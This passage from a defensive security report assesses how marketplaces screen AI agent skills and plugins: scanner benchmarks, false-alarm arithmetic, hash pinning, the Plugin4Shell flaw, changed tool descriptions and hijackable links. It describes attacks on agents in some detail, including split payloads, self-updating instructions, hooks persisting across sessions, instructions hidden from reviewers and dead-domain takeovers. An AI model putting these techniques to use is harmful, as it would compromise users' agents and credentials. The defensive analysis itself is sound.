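A one-time check still seems useful against many attacks. ClawHavoc accounted for nearly all the malicious skills in Koi's first audit of ClawHub, so a rule against that campaign's few tricks would have removed most of them. On npm, about four-fifths of the malware that Guo and colleagues studied did not try to evade detection.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 82 posed as something harmless and 49 did not. The detector examined only each skill's own files at one moment, so a single-step evaluation was enough to find all 131. For the same reason, the scan can't measure how many malicious skills such an evaluation misses.

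A marketplace should therefore run the cheap check first. Suppose it has 100 malicious skills, of which 80 use no evasion, as on npm. If the check catches nine in ten of those 80 and none of the others, it removes 72 skills for very little money. Of the 28 that remain, 20 use evasion, so their share has risen from 20% to 71%. An operator who then buys a slightly better version of the same check is spending money to catch the other 8, when the 20 that use evasion are the larger problem.

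The 20 may also cause a disproportionate share of the harm, because an extension that misbehaves immediately has little time to gain users, while ShadyPanda's extensions had years. The number of malicious skills removed is therefore a poor measure of the harm prevented.

Simple checks force attackers to hide, which may take enough money and effort to deter most of them from an operation like xz. This is much less true of agent extensions, where an editable page like AIR's costs about as much as a domain name.

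### Which failures a better scanner can repair

Some of the failures here come from scanners whose analysis was not thorough enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a skill advertised as a fix for remote-access problems. Its instructions tell the agent to gather diagnostic files, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the collection, and a script uploads everything. No single file contains the whole theft, but all three are in the package, so a scanner that follows data from one file to another can find it. Their scanner does this, and it led them to 400 confirmed malicious skills among 150,108.

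In other cases, no improvement to the scanner would help, because the evidence did not exist at the time of the review or was somewhere the marketplace could not look.

| What the check missed | Was the evidence available at review? | What a better scan could do |
|---|---|---|
| A payload divided among files in one package | Yes | Find it by following data between the files |
| A date in the code, as in the NuGet packages | Yes | Often find it by analysing the code |
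| A payload that only the target can decrypt, as in event-stream | Only in unreadable form | Refuse code that it cannot read |
| A harmful later version, as with postmark-mcp | No | Nothing until the new version arrives |
| A linked page that changes, as in AIR's experiment | No | Report the link and who owns the site |
| A change inside a remote MCP server | No | Record who runs it |
| Two publishers' tools that are harmful together | Not in either submission | Label what each tool can do |
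| A note saved in an earlier session | No | Report that the extension can write to memory |

A perfect scan on the day of first publication would have found a harmful payload in only one of the five marketplace cases, ClawHavoc, and only if it followed the links. However, ClawHavoc involved far more skills than the other four cases combined.

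## Examining an extension before admitting it

A marketplace can examine a submission in six steps, ordered roughly by the resources they require. It can check the publisher's identity, list every file and link, scan the files with fixed rules, have a language model read them, run the extension in a sandbox to observe its behavior, and pass it to a human reviewer. Several of these steps can find a dormant payload, but none can find one that does not exist yet. The list of links does show where a later payload could come from.

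### Checking the publisher

Identity checks take little work because the marketplace already has each account's history. They do not show whether an extension contains dormant code. They are mainly useful for spotting counterfeits, such as the Paperclip look-alikes, and for finding the rest of a campaign once someone has caught part of it.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. Only 50 accounts published them, and two of those accounts published 569 (81%). The collection method exaggerates this concentration, because the researchers looked for other skills by accounts they already knew to be malicious. Still, the search worked, and a marketplace can run the same one every time it removes a skill.

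Some campaigns use several accounts. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills, with 19 skills in total. The skills in each group seemed to have unconnected authors but used the same attacker-controlled infrastructure. An operator can find such groups only by recording which addresses each skill uses, and the next step includes this.

An extension's download count is a poor substitute for knowing who published it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate these counts, and they saw many malicious skills reach high counts before being removed.

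### Listing files and links

An inventory should list every file in the package, every hook, every other package the extension installs, every outside address and every place the extension writes to outside its own folder. Software can compile most of it. Like the list of links in the previous section, the inventory is meant to show who could change the extension's behaviour after admission.

A skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, checks every few hours for a newer version of itself and replaces its own instructions with whatever the site supplies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that whoever runs Moltbook could use this to take over the agents of 1.5 million users, though they do not report that this has happened. They advise developers to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. An operator deciding whether to admit a skill could reasonably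 refuse any that updates itself, since an honest developer can publish new versions through the marketplace.

The list of places an extension writes to can expose a different kind of delayed attack. During setup, one of the 703 skills from ClawHub added a hook to Claude Code's settings. Every later session then fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. A list that covered only the skill's own folder could omit the hook.

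Some attacks are easier to notice in a list of the addresses an extension contacts than in its code. Etteib and colleagues describe a stock-analysis skill that sent all its requests through a server the attacker controlled. The whole attack was one line of configuration, and the skill ran no suspicious commands and read no private files. A reviewer with a list of addresses could ask why a stock tool needed that server. Unit 42 also recommends comparing an extension's outside connections with its documentation.

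### Scanning with fixed rules

A fixed-rule scanner compares files with a list of known warning signs. The narrowest kind looks only for exact copies of known malware. For example, VirusTotal (2026) describes a plug-in for agents that can block files outright, but only those whose hashes it has already flagged. The plug-in automatically uploads new program files for analysis but never scripts or text, so it would not send VirusTotal a new malicious SKILL.md.

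MalSkillBench is the largest test of such tools on skills. Of its 3,944 malicious skills, 703 are the ones from ClawHub and 27 come from the scanners' own test suites. The researchers had a language model create the other 3,214 by inserting attacks into ordinary skills. They kept a generated skill only if its harmful behaviour appeared in a sandbox or, for attacks made only of instructions, if the agent recognised the attack and refused. For comparison, they used the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they assumed were benign because the skills had passed ClawHub's screening.

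Snyk Agent Scan flagged 28.7% of the malicious skills and raised 82 false alarms. VirusTotal flagged 21.6% of them and raised only 4 false alarms. Other fixed-rule tools flagged between 8.7% and 84.0%, but the one that flagged the most malicious skills also flagged 2,542 of the 4,000 benign ones.

VirusTotal did much better on the 703 real skills alone, with a recall of 87.9%. Of these, 609 delivered malware, usually through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of them. It caught only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords or keys. The researchers found the real skills through public reports, so VirusTotal may already have had many of the files on record. The 87.9% therefore reflects detection of a familiar campaign and is a poor guide to how well VirusTotal would detect a new one.

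Counting a scanner's alerts does not help much either. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, ran YARA, a widely used pattern-matching tool, on 140 skills. It raised an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one. Longer and more capable skills presumably contain more text for the rules to match.

These false alarms can affect essential tools. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes a small firm's test of SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA. SkillSpector advised against installing 15 skills, almost all of them official plugins, including one for creating skills. The firm ran only the scanner's fixed rules, without its optional language model.

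Fixed rules have one advantage against delayed attacks: a scanner can apply them to a file whether or not the attack's trigger has been met. It can find a date in a script, or a download command in a guide that the agent rarely opens.

### Reading by a language model

A language model can read a skill's instructions and scripts together and judge whether they fit its stated purpose. In MalSkillBench, this greatly raised recall for three scanners. Sentry's scanner, which combines fixed rules with a model, found 98.4% of the malicious skills, Cisco's found 92.7%, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard found 86.6%. Sentry's also flagged 937 benign skills, Cisco's 1,465, and AI-Infra-Guard 620, because benign skills also install programs, run commands and ask for access keys. A fourth tool, LLM Guard, found only 44.6% of the malicious skills, so using a model does not guarantee good results. The three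 better scanners ran on small models, and a marketplace that uses a stronger one may do better.

Some attacks were staged, meaning that harmless-looking instructions prepared a file that a script then used. The three better scanners each found about 99% or more of these. Attacks made only of instructions were harder to detect. Sentry's scanner found 97.6% of them, Cisco's 83.1% and AI-Infra-Guard 74.8%. The weakest results were for skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard found 35.8% of these and Cisco's scanner 32.1%. The paid recommendations from money-radar roughly fit this category.

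MalSkillBench contains very few delayed attacks, so the results for them are unknown. It classifies attacks by what they do and where the attacker puts them, but not by when they act. Each generated skill was run once in a sandbox, for at most six minutes, with a request that matched its advertised purpose. A payload set for 2027 would normally have done nothing during that run and been discarded. The collection does include 238 generated skills that arrange to keep running later, but they do so immediately. Sentry's 98.4% is therefore no evidence that it would find a dormant payload. A model can detect an explicitly written trigger, but MalSkillBench does not measure how often this happens.

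MalSkills, a scanner designed by Wang, Wang and colleagues, uses rules and a model to pick out sensitive operations, such as reading a password file. It traces how data moves between these operations, and the model then judges whether the result is malicious. On 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, MalSkills found 92 of the malicious ones and raised 5 false alarms. Without the rules, it found only 27. Without the model's final judgement, it found 82 but raised 49 false alarms.

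MalSkills' results also depended on the model it used. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found 70 malicious skills and raised 14 false alarms. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it found 95 and raised 24. A marketplace that switches models should therefore retest its scanner before relying on it.

Scanning every skill with a model is cheap. Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills by first running a small model on each one and measuring which passages received the most attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of a text influences the model. They then passed only each skill's top five passages to a larger model for judgement. This cost about $34, compared with an estimated $76 for running the larger model on the full text of every skill. Both figures are less than a tenth of a cent per skill, so the saving hardly matters to a marketplace.

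The better argument for their method is its accuracy. Of the 131 skills that the researchers confirmed as malicious, it found 109, while a model that read each skill in full found 81. Of the 82 that posed as something harmless, their method found 68 and the full reading found 37. One of these claimed to back up passwords securely but uploaded the user's private keys. A model that reads the whole skill can apparently miss such an instruction in pages of ordinary documentation.

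The 83% recall figure (109 of 131) leaves out any malicious skills that both methods missed. The other method found 81, including 59 of the same skills. If the two methods missed skills independently, the total would be about 109 × 81 / 59, or 150, and both would have missed about 19. The real number is probably higher, because the same model made the final judgement in both methods and is likely to repeat its mistakes. In a laboratory test with known answers, the five-passage method found only 11 of 21 malicious skills, with no false alarms.

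### Detonation

Detonation tests an extension by observing what an agent does with it, whereas fixed rules and language models examine its contents. Zenity describes a typical design, in which a live agent uses the skill in a sandbox stocked with bait, such as fake passwords. The system records the domains the agent contacts, the packages it downloads and the files it touches. Zenity, which offers such a service, gave no error rates.

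Truong-Le and colleagues provide better evidence. Their system combines fixed rules, detonation and a group of language models that weigh the results. The models can consult, among other sources, the Agentic Skills Top 10, a list of risks from the security organisation OWASP whose entry AST01 covers malicious skills. The researchers tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills not used to build it, and varied the evidence the models received.

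| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills found (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and fixed-rule results | 28 | 3 |
| Content and detonation results | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Detonation helped the most, finding nine more malicious skills and removing most of the false alarms. Adding fixed-rule results alone made the models flag too few skills as malicious, but adding them alongside detonation results helped. However, the sample is small. Five false alarms among 60 skills is about 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 18%.

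Each detonation lasted up to five minutes, and the models then took an average of 156 seconds on eight expensive graphics processors. Guo, Jia and colleagues report that major platforms were receiving over 500 new skills a day. Examining 500 this way would take up to 63 hours, so a marketplace would need three systems in parallel to keep up. A large company could afford that, but a registry run by volunteers probably could not.

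Detonation can reveal a payload behind a link if the page is already harmful, and it can show several files working together. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss delayed behaviour and behaviour that needs a particular input. The agent in their sandbox also does not run unknown remote code, but records the attempt instead. This is sensible, and the attempt is often suspicious enough by itself, but the test cannot show what a second stage would have done.

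An operator can make detonation more useful by choosing requests from the inventory. For Tidy Minutes, at least one request should be for the minutes of a board meeting, so that the agent opens the file of board-meeting rules.

### Human review

Human reviewers can judge things that scanners handle badly, such as whether a publisher has a good reason to control a link, but they are slow. If reviewing a skill takes 20 minutes, 500 submissions a day would occupy about 21 full-time reviewers. Unit 42's advice to audit every package line by line is practical for a company that installs ten skills, but hardly practical for a marketplace.

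Reviewers also disagree. Two of the researchers independently read the 359 flagged skills from the scan of 134,934, and 121 (34%) remained in dispute. They described 83% of the flags as correct, but that figure excludes the disputed skills and another 80 that were security-testing tools. If all 201 excluded skills were false alarms, only 36% of the flags would be correct.

In MalSkillBench, by contrast, two reviewers agreed on all 300 generated skills they checked. They had records of what each skill did in the sandbox, which probably helped. The comparison is not entirely fair, because these skills had already passed an automated check for malicious behaviour, while the 359 included many borderline cases. Even so, it makes sense to run a suspicious extension in a sandbox before a person reviews it, so that the reviewer can assess its behaviour as well as its wording.

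A reviewer should receive the evidence as well as a score. Truong-Le and colleagues describe a benign research skill that their system rated 92 out of 100 for maliciousness, even though the same report listed the skill's installation command as harmless and recorded no sign of malware from detonation. Anyone who read the findings would have noticed the contradiction.

Some malicious skills hide instructions from reviewers, as the title of VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) indicates. Reviewers should therefore read the raw files as well as the formatted page.

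### False alarms among 10,000 skills

Half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, which makes scanners' warnings look far more reliable than they would be in a marketplace. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. Snyk Agent Scan detected 28.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench, so it would find about 29 of these. It also flagged 82 of the 4,000 benign skills in the test, or 2.05%, so it would flag about 203 of the marketplace's 9,900 benign skills. Only 12% of its warnings would then be correct, compared with 93% in MalSkillBench.

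The table does the same for the other tools, using Truong-Le and colleagues' own results for their system. Review time is based on an assumed 20 minutes per flagged skill.

| Tool | Malicious skills found (of 100) | Benign skills flagged (of 9,900) | Correct warnings | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 22 | 10 | 69% | 11 hours |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 203 | 12% | 77 hours |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | 85 | 825 | 9% | 303 hours |
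| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 1,535 | 5% | 541 hours |
| Cisco's scanner with a model | 93 | 3,626 | 2% | 1,240 hours |
| Sentry's scanner with a model | 98 | 2,319 | 4% | 806 hours |

VirusTotal's warnings are reliable enough for a marketplace to block a skill automatically while its publisher appeals. Blocking everything that Sentry's scanner flags would remove almost a quarter of the legitimate skills, so its warnings are better used to choose which skills to detonate or review. A marketplace could run both tools, but it should still detonate some of the skills that neither flags, since a well-hidden payload is likely to be among them.

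The proportion of malicious skills matters as much as the choice of tool. The scan of 134,934 skills confirmed about one in 1,000 as malicious. At that rate, the marketplace would have 10 malicious skills, and Sentry's scanner would raise more than 230 false alarms for each malicious skill it found.

False alarms could also be much rarer than the table suggests. When Wang, Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills, it flagged 620, and they confirmed 400 as malicious. The other 220 are 0.15% of the skills scanned, compared with a 5% false-alarm rate in their benchmark. One likely reason is that both their benchmark and MalSkillBench used popular skills as benign examples, which probably do more than the average skill. An operator can estimate its own rate by running a scanner on a few hundred of its recent submissions and reviewing what it flags.

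### Why results for the same scanner differ

Even a single scanner can perform very differently from one study to the next. Four of the studies tested Cisco's.

| Study | Setup | Malicious skills found | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Fixed rules only | 36% of 3,944 | 10% of 4,000 |
| MalSkillBench | With GPT-5.4 mini | 93% of 3,944 | 37% of 4,000 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | With GPT-5.3 Codex | 93 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
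| Truong-Le and colleagues | Fixed rules only | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With Qwen3 8B, a small model | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 |
| Etteib and colleagues | Not stated | 10 of 65 | 0 of 13 |

The choice of samples explains much of this. Etteib and colleagues tested it on skills that their own method or a full reading by the same model had flagged, which favours their method. Wang, Wang and colleagues took their malicious skills from publicly reported attacks, which scanners are more likely to recognise. The choice of model also matters. Adding a model greatly increased recall in MalSkillBench, but a much smaller model made the scanner worse in both respects in Truong-Le and colleagues' test.

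Vendors' tests of their own tools deserve particular caution. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk report that their most serious categories of warning caught 90–100% of 76 confirmed malicious skills. But they found those 76 by reviewing skills their scanner had flagged, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Snyk Agent Scan's score of 28.7% in MalSkillBench is more informative. The setups may have differed, though, since Guo, Jia and colleagues list the scanner as a fixed-rule tool, while Snyk's researchers describe using language models as well.

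Requiring several scanners to agree reduces false alarms but lets more malicious skills through. Guo, Jia and colleagues combined one of the two best skill scanners with a software package scanner and a prompt injection detector. Requiring all three to agree cut false alarms to between 1.2% and 1.6% of benign skills, but recall fell to about 36%. Scanners with the same blind spot can also all miss the same attack. AIR's landing-page skill passed scanners from both Cisco and NVIDIA, according to The Next Web.

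### ClawHub's screening from February to May 2026

After the ClawHavoc reports in February 2026, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan, and blocked downloads of those flagged as malicious. Unit 42 audited the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many ClawHub had blocked, so the screening's failure rate can't be calculated, but the five skills show several ways screening can fail.

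Two of the five were the skills from May that reused ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite. One had a verdict of "Pass" and the other had no verdict, but both were available. This failure is the hardest to excuse, because the trick was already well known and a fixed rule could have checked for it. A marketplace should also keep a skill unavailable until it has a verdict.

A third skill contained a file larger than many scanners will process, and VirusTotal rated the skill clean. If a scanner skips a file, the operator should treat the check as failed. The security firm JFrog had publicly reported this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. Regularly searching published reports for the names of listed skills would have caught it without any scanning.

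The remaining two, money-radar and letssendit, contained no conventional malware. letssendit had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to launch a new token. Once enough agents had joined, the publisher could buy the token at the lowest price before giving any to them. Running one copy in a sandbox could not have shown the whole scheme, because the trigger depended on how many other people had installed it. A human reviewer could still have questioned why the skill sent users' money to its publisher.

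Wang, Wang and colleagues found more evidence of gaps in screening. Of the 400 malicious skills they confirmed, 262 came from three registries that already had security checks, including 230 from ClawHub. Nobody had previously disclosed these 262. However, the ClawHub sample came partly from an archive, so users may no longer have been able to install some of its skills.

On 1 June, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA to help screen skills. Unit 42's audit ended before then, so it does not show how well the current system works.

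### What an admission verdict should record

A plain "Pass" gives users no idea what someone checked, and it gives the next reviewer nowhere to start. A more useful verdict for Tidy Minutes might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact commit and hash, and the version of every package it installs |
| Links and remote parts | One name-lookup server, run by the developer; tool definitions saved, server code not examined |
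| Scanners | The name and version of each scanner, the model it used and any files it skipped |
| Conditions tested | 20 requests for minutes, two of them for board meetings, on Linux in English with a named model |
| Conditions not tested | Other dates, languages and operating systems; use alongside other extensions |
| Blocked actions | None |
| Date and expiry | Examined 1 December 2026; expires 31 December 2026, or sooner if a new version appears |

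The list of untested conditions is easy to leave out, but it may be the most useful entry when someone later reports odd behaviour. If a user in Japan reports it on 29 February, an investigator can immediately see that nobody tested the extension in Japanese or on that date.

A verdict's expiry date should depend on how much of the extension can change without a new version. ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* reports several potentially dangerous behaviours in skills, most of them safe in the current version but some already exploited. A self-contained skill pinned to one version might reasonably keep its verdict for a year and then be re-examined, mainly so that improved scanners can check it. An extension with a remote server or an editable page needs a much shorter period. With a 30-day expiry, a harmful change made to a linked page at a random time would wait an average of 15 days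 for the next examination, and 30 days at most. If nobody renews the verdict before it expires, the marketplace should stop offering the extension to new users.

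## Making sure the reviewed version is the one that runs

An admission verdict applies to one version of an extension, so it protects users only if they install that version and somebody looks again before they get a different one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record a hash of everything the reviewer examined.
2. Install the extension by that hash instead of by its name or branch.
3. Check that the files that arrived match the hash.
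4. Compare each update with the approved version.
5. Ask for fresh approval if the instructions, permissions or links have changed.

The third step sounds like a formality, but in 2026 four popular coding agents turned out to be skipping it.

### Recording and checking a hash

If someone adds a duck to Tidy Minutes' date script after the review, the script's hash changes completely, and a program can detect the change without analyzing what the script does.

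The recorded hashes must cover everything the extension installs. A developer who had pinned event-stream to version 3.3.6 in September 2018 would still have received the payload in October through flatmap-stream, a dependency that event-stream did not pin. The marketplace therefore needs a hash for Tidy Minutes and one for each package it depends on. A list of names and version numbers is weaker because it can't be used to check whether the contents have changed.

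One example of this check is in a draft change to the installer of Molecule AI, an agent platform. The installer hashes every file in the plugin, sorts the results by file path and hashes the whole list. If the final hash differs from the expected value, the installer deletes the plugin and stops before the plugin's set-up script runs. If the check came after the script, a malicious script could finish its work before the check began.

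However, the draft puts the expected hash in the plugin's own manifest, the file that describes the plugin, so anyone who replaces the whole plugin can replace the hash too. The hash also doesn't cover the manifest, because a file can't contain its own hash, and including a hash is optional. To protect against dishonest publishers, a marketplace should keep the hashes in its own catalogue, where publishers can't edit them, and refuse to install any plugin that lacks one.

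### Deciding which updates need approval

Users may have no easy way to see what an update changed. *Skill Issues* (2026) summarises research by the security firm Orca on a skills marketplace that provided no changelog or version comparison. The researchers got malicious skills past the marketplace's security audits, and in one of three demonstrations they used an update to make a skill harmful. They recommend that operators scan continuously and let users inspect updates in detail.

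Comparing two versions of an extension is usually much easier than reviewing the whole extension, and would have exposed the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp at once. It may also help language models, because it leaves less ordinary text to read. Each new version should be compared with the last one that somebody approved, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

For Tidy Minutes, the marketplace might sort changes like this:

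| Change in the update | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| A corrected spelling mistake in the licence | Nobody, if the scans pass |
| A faster date script that contacts nothing new | A reviewer, who reads the changed lines |
| An instruction to save a second copy of the minutes in a shared folder | A reviewer |
| A new web or email address anywhere in the package | A reviewer, who checks who owns it |
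| A new hook | A reviewer, then the user |
| A request for access to the user's calendar | A reviewer, then the user |

Watching only for new permissions would not be enough. A new address revealed the attack by postmark-mcp, which already had permission to send email and so needed no new permission to send copies to its publisher.

People who are asked to approve every change will soon do so without reading if the requests come every week, though asking them would save the marketplace work. The reviewers' workload seems manageable. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 extensions, each with one update a month, and a comparison takes five minutes to read. If a tenth of the updates need a reviewer, the work takes about three hours a day. Skills consist mainly of instructions, so the true share could easily be half, which would take about 14 hours a day, or two full-time reviewers.

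### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four can install a plugin pinned to a particular commit, identified by a 40-character hash. They requested that commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the pin would still look intact. The victim did not have to click on anything.

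After fetching the plugin, the agent should check which commit is actually on the disk and stop unless it is the pinned one. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes adding this missing check as a single-line fix.

An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this can happen: the developer turns dishonest, someone steals the developer's account, or the repository changes hands. These are the main situations in which a pin is supposed to protect users.

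AIR found the flaw in May and told the four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared its account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
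| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by 27 September | No changelog entry describes such a check |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it | Google is retiring the program and moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

Microsoft may have fixed Copilot since then, so a security team should check for a newer release before relying on its pins. Reading the documentation is not enough, because GitHub's reference page, according to Digital Matters, describes a pinned installation as immune to changes in the repository's branches.

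The quiet fix in Claude Code creates a similar problem, because a company that updates only when the release notes mention security would have had no reason to install version 2.1.179. Digital Matters also found no vendor advisory and no CVE number, the identifier that many companies use to track vulnerabilities, so scanners that rely on CVE numbers would have missed the flaw. It is safer to set minimum versions by hand, at 2.1.179 for Claude Code and 0.146.0 for Codex.

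AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for extensions, and some of its claims are too strong. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, but ClawHavoc came seven months earlier. The "millions of agents affected" in its headline is the number exposed, not the number of victims. The evidence for the flaw itself is good, because two vendors fixed it and the new check is listed in OpenAI's changelog.

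AIR also argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent, not the marketplace, turns a pin into installed files. A marketplace could restrict which sites may host plugins, but AIR says this would exclude sites the agents officially support and would not help users of Gemini CLI. However, AIR reports that customers of its own marketplace were unaffected, so a marketplace can apparently offer some protection. One option is to host a copy containing only the reviewed files and point the catalogue there. This should block the attack even in an agent without the fix, because the developer would no longer control the repository from which the agent fetches the plugin. The marketplace's own repository would then become a more attractive target.

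A company can also check pins without relying on the agent. Its security team can hash the plugin files on employees' machines and compare the results with the marketplace's record. The record should be on a different machine, because a malicious plugin in Claude Code has all of the user's permissions and could alter a local copy.

These precautions will matter more as plugins become portable. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced an open standard, published in August with OpenAI, Microsoft and others, that lets developers build a plugin once for all compatible agents. A pinned plugin that is safe in an agent that verifies the pin could then be unsafe in another that doesn't. A marketplace could help by listing the agent versions it has tested.

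### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Pinning a plugin does not pin the tool descriptions that a remote MCP server sends. The model reads these descriptions to decide when and how to use each tool, so they act as instructions. The security firm Invariant Labs warned in 2025 that a server can change a description after the user has approved the tool. For example, the description of Tidy Minutes' name-lookup tool might read "Finds a colleague's full name" in March. In June, the server might add a request to put a duck in the minutes.

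The procedure for files works here too. When someone approves a tool, the client (the part of the agent that connects to the server) can store a hash of the tool's name, description and input format. It can recompute the hash each time the server sends its list of tools, and withhold any tool whose hash has changed until someone approves it.

OpenAI's directory comes fairly close to this by holding back new or changed definitions until they pass automated checks, although a person may not review them. Molecule AI plans a stricter version: developers would cryptographically sign their tool definitions, and the platform would refuse to connect if the definitions had changed since the last verified session. According to its documentation, this is a long-term measure, and users should inspect plugin manifests by hand in the meantime.

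An operator shouldn't assume that other clients ask for approval again. An easy way to check is to connect each client to a test server, approve a harmless tool, change one word of its description and see whether the client reports the change. The operator should repeat this check after each major update to the client.

In Molecule AI's plan, comparing the new definition with the approved one matters more than signing, because it catches a change no matter who made it. A dishonest developer can sign a harmful description, just as Jia Tan signed the harmful xz releases.

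Even a perfect comparison of tool definitions misses changes in the code behind them. The hidden recipient in postmark-mcp was in the code that sent the email, so a hash of the tool definition would probably have stayed the same. Users downloaded postmark-mcp as a package, and a hash of that package would have changed. With a remote server, the marketplace has no package to hash, so it can limit the harm only by considering who runs the server and how much access users give it.

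### Pages that change while the package stays the same

A pin also does not cover the web pages that an extension reads at run time. Estimates of how many skills have this problem depend heavily on how the problem is defined. PromptArmor, a security firm, found an external package or web address in 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills. The two estimates given earlier, AIR's 12.5% and Snyk's 2.9%, used narrower definitions.

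PromptArmor's figure is probably the best guide to how many skills need an inventory of their links, and AIR's to how many need a decision about those links. Neither is an estimate of how many skills are malicious. A well-known company could change its linked documentation at any time, but most such changes will be corrections and new screenshots.

### Links that nobody owns

The most avoidable risk from remote content is a link to a domain or account that its original owner no longer controls. If a domain registration lapses or a developer abandons an account name, someone else may be able to claim it and supply whatever the extension fetches.

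AIR studied this in research it calls SkillJacking. It reports that 925 skills were hijacked through the repositories behind them and that 134,000 agents were affected. These hijackings were almost certainly a demonstration by AIR's own researchers, so they are not evidence that criminals have done the same. AIR does not name the hijacker when it gives the figures, but it presents the hijacking as something it showed, alongside its landing-page experiment. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* says that the skills relied on dead links and that AIR registered those links itself. Sequoia is an investor in AIR and presumably heard this from the company.

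Sequoia describes the 134,000 agents as those that had installed the skills. AIR could probably have controlled fewer than that at any moment, because an agent that never followed a skill's dead link would have received nothing from AIR.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that agents act on such links. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on researchers who examined 8,265 files that large companies' websites publish for language models to read. In 120 of them, each on a different site, the researchers found package or domain names that nobody had registered. They registered a handful and published packages that would contact their server when run. The first response came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen followed. The researchers could see that coding agents, including Claude and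 Codex, had started the installations. The names came from company websites instead of skills, but an agent that installs such a package named on a website would probably also install one named in a skill.

Scammers have exploited a related mistake, in which authors, as they often do, put a made-up address in their documentation as an example without checking whether anyone can register it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the security firm Manifold Security found such domains in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. Only some visitors were redirected to scams, and the firm observed the redirects on Macs. The Hacker News (2026) describes another placeholder domain, mentioned in more than 1,700 repositories, whose site tries to trick Windows users into running a harmful command. A reviewer who opened such a link on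 a different operating system might have seen nothing unusual.

Placeholders are easy to fix. Authors can use example.com, which nobody can register because it is permanently reserved for documentation. Marketplaces can reject other placeholders automatically.

Dead links are also much easier to find than malicious pages. A program can check every domain, account and package name in the catalogue each day and report any that no longer exist. The marketplace can then suspend the extension until its developer removes the link. The program must also detect when a name changes owner, because a dead domain that someone has just bought will appear to work again.

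### Bundling, mirroring, allow-listing or forbidding

A marketplace has four main ways to deal with the links that remain.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main drawback | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle the content in the package | The package's hash covers it | It goes out of date between versions | Instructions, templates and style guides |
| Mirror it on the marketplace's server | Only the marketplace can change it | The marketplace must store it, review updates and respect licences | Programs, and documentation that many extensions share |
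| Allow-list approved sources | It limits who can change the content | An approved source can still turn harmful | Live data, such as exchange rates |
| Forbid it | The extension no longer depends on it | Users lose some useful extensions | Self-updating skills and links without a known owner |

Bundling is the best default for instructions. If AIR's landing-page skill had contained a copy of Google's set-up guide, AIR would have had to publish a new version to change it, and comparing the versions would have shown the new text. Bundling would also have made each change to money-radar's product list a visible update. These benefits justify using a guide that is a month old, but a month-old list of share prices would be useless.

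Mirroring provides similar protection without making every developer include the same large files. It also fits the advice in The Hacker News that companies should route new skills through a single source they control. But someone has to keep the copies current. If a mirrored program has a security flaw, every extension that uses it stays vulnerable until the marketplace approves the fixed version.

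An allow-list would probably have stopped AIR, whose page was on a domain that Google did not own. But approving a whole domain is risky when anyone can publish there, as on GitHub or the public text-sharing site that ClawHavoc's attackers used. For such sites, the marketplace should approve particular accounts and pinned files instead. It also has to enforce the list. Checking the links written in a package will not stop an agent from opening others, but a company can block those connections by applying the list to its agents' network access.

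Forbidding all outside content would be very disruptive, affecting more than half of all skills by PromptArmor's count. Forbidding only outside instructions that can change, as the broader version of Chrome's remote-code rule does, would affect about one in eight by AIR's count, and many of those could comply by bundling a page with the skill. This narrower ban seems reasonable, even though a model can still mistake data for instructions.

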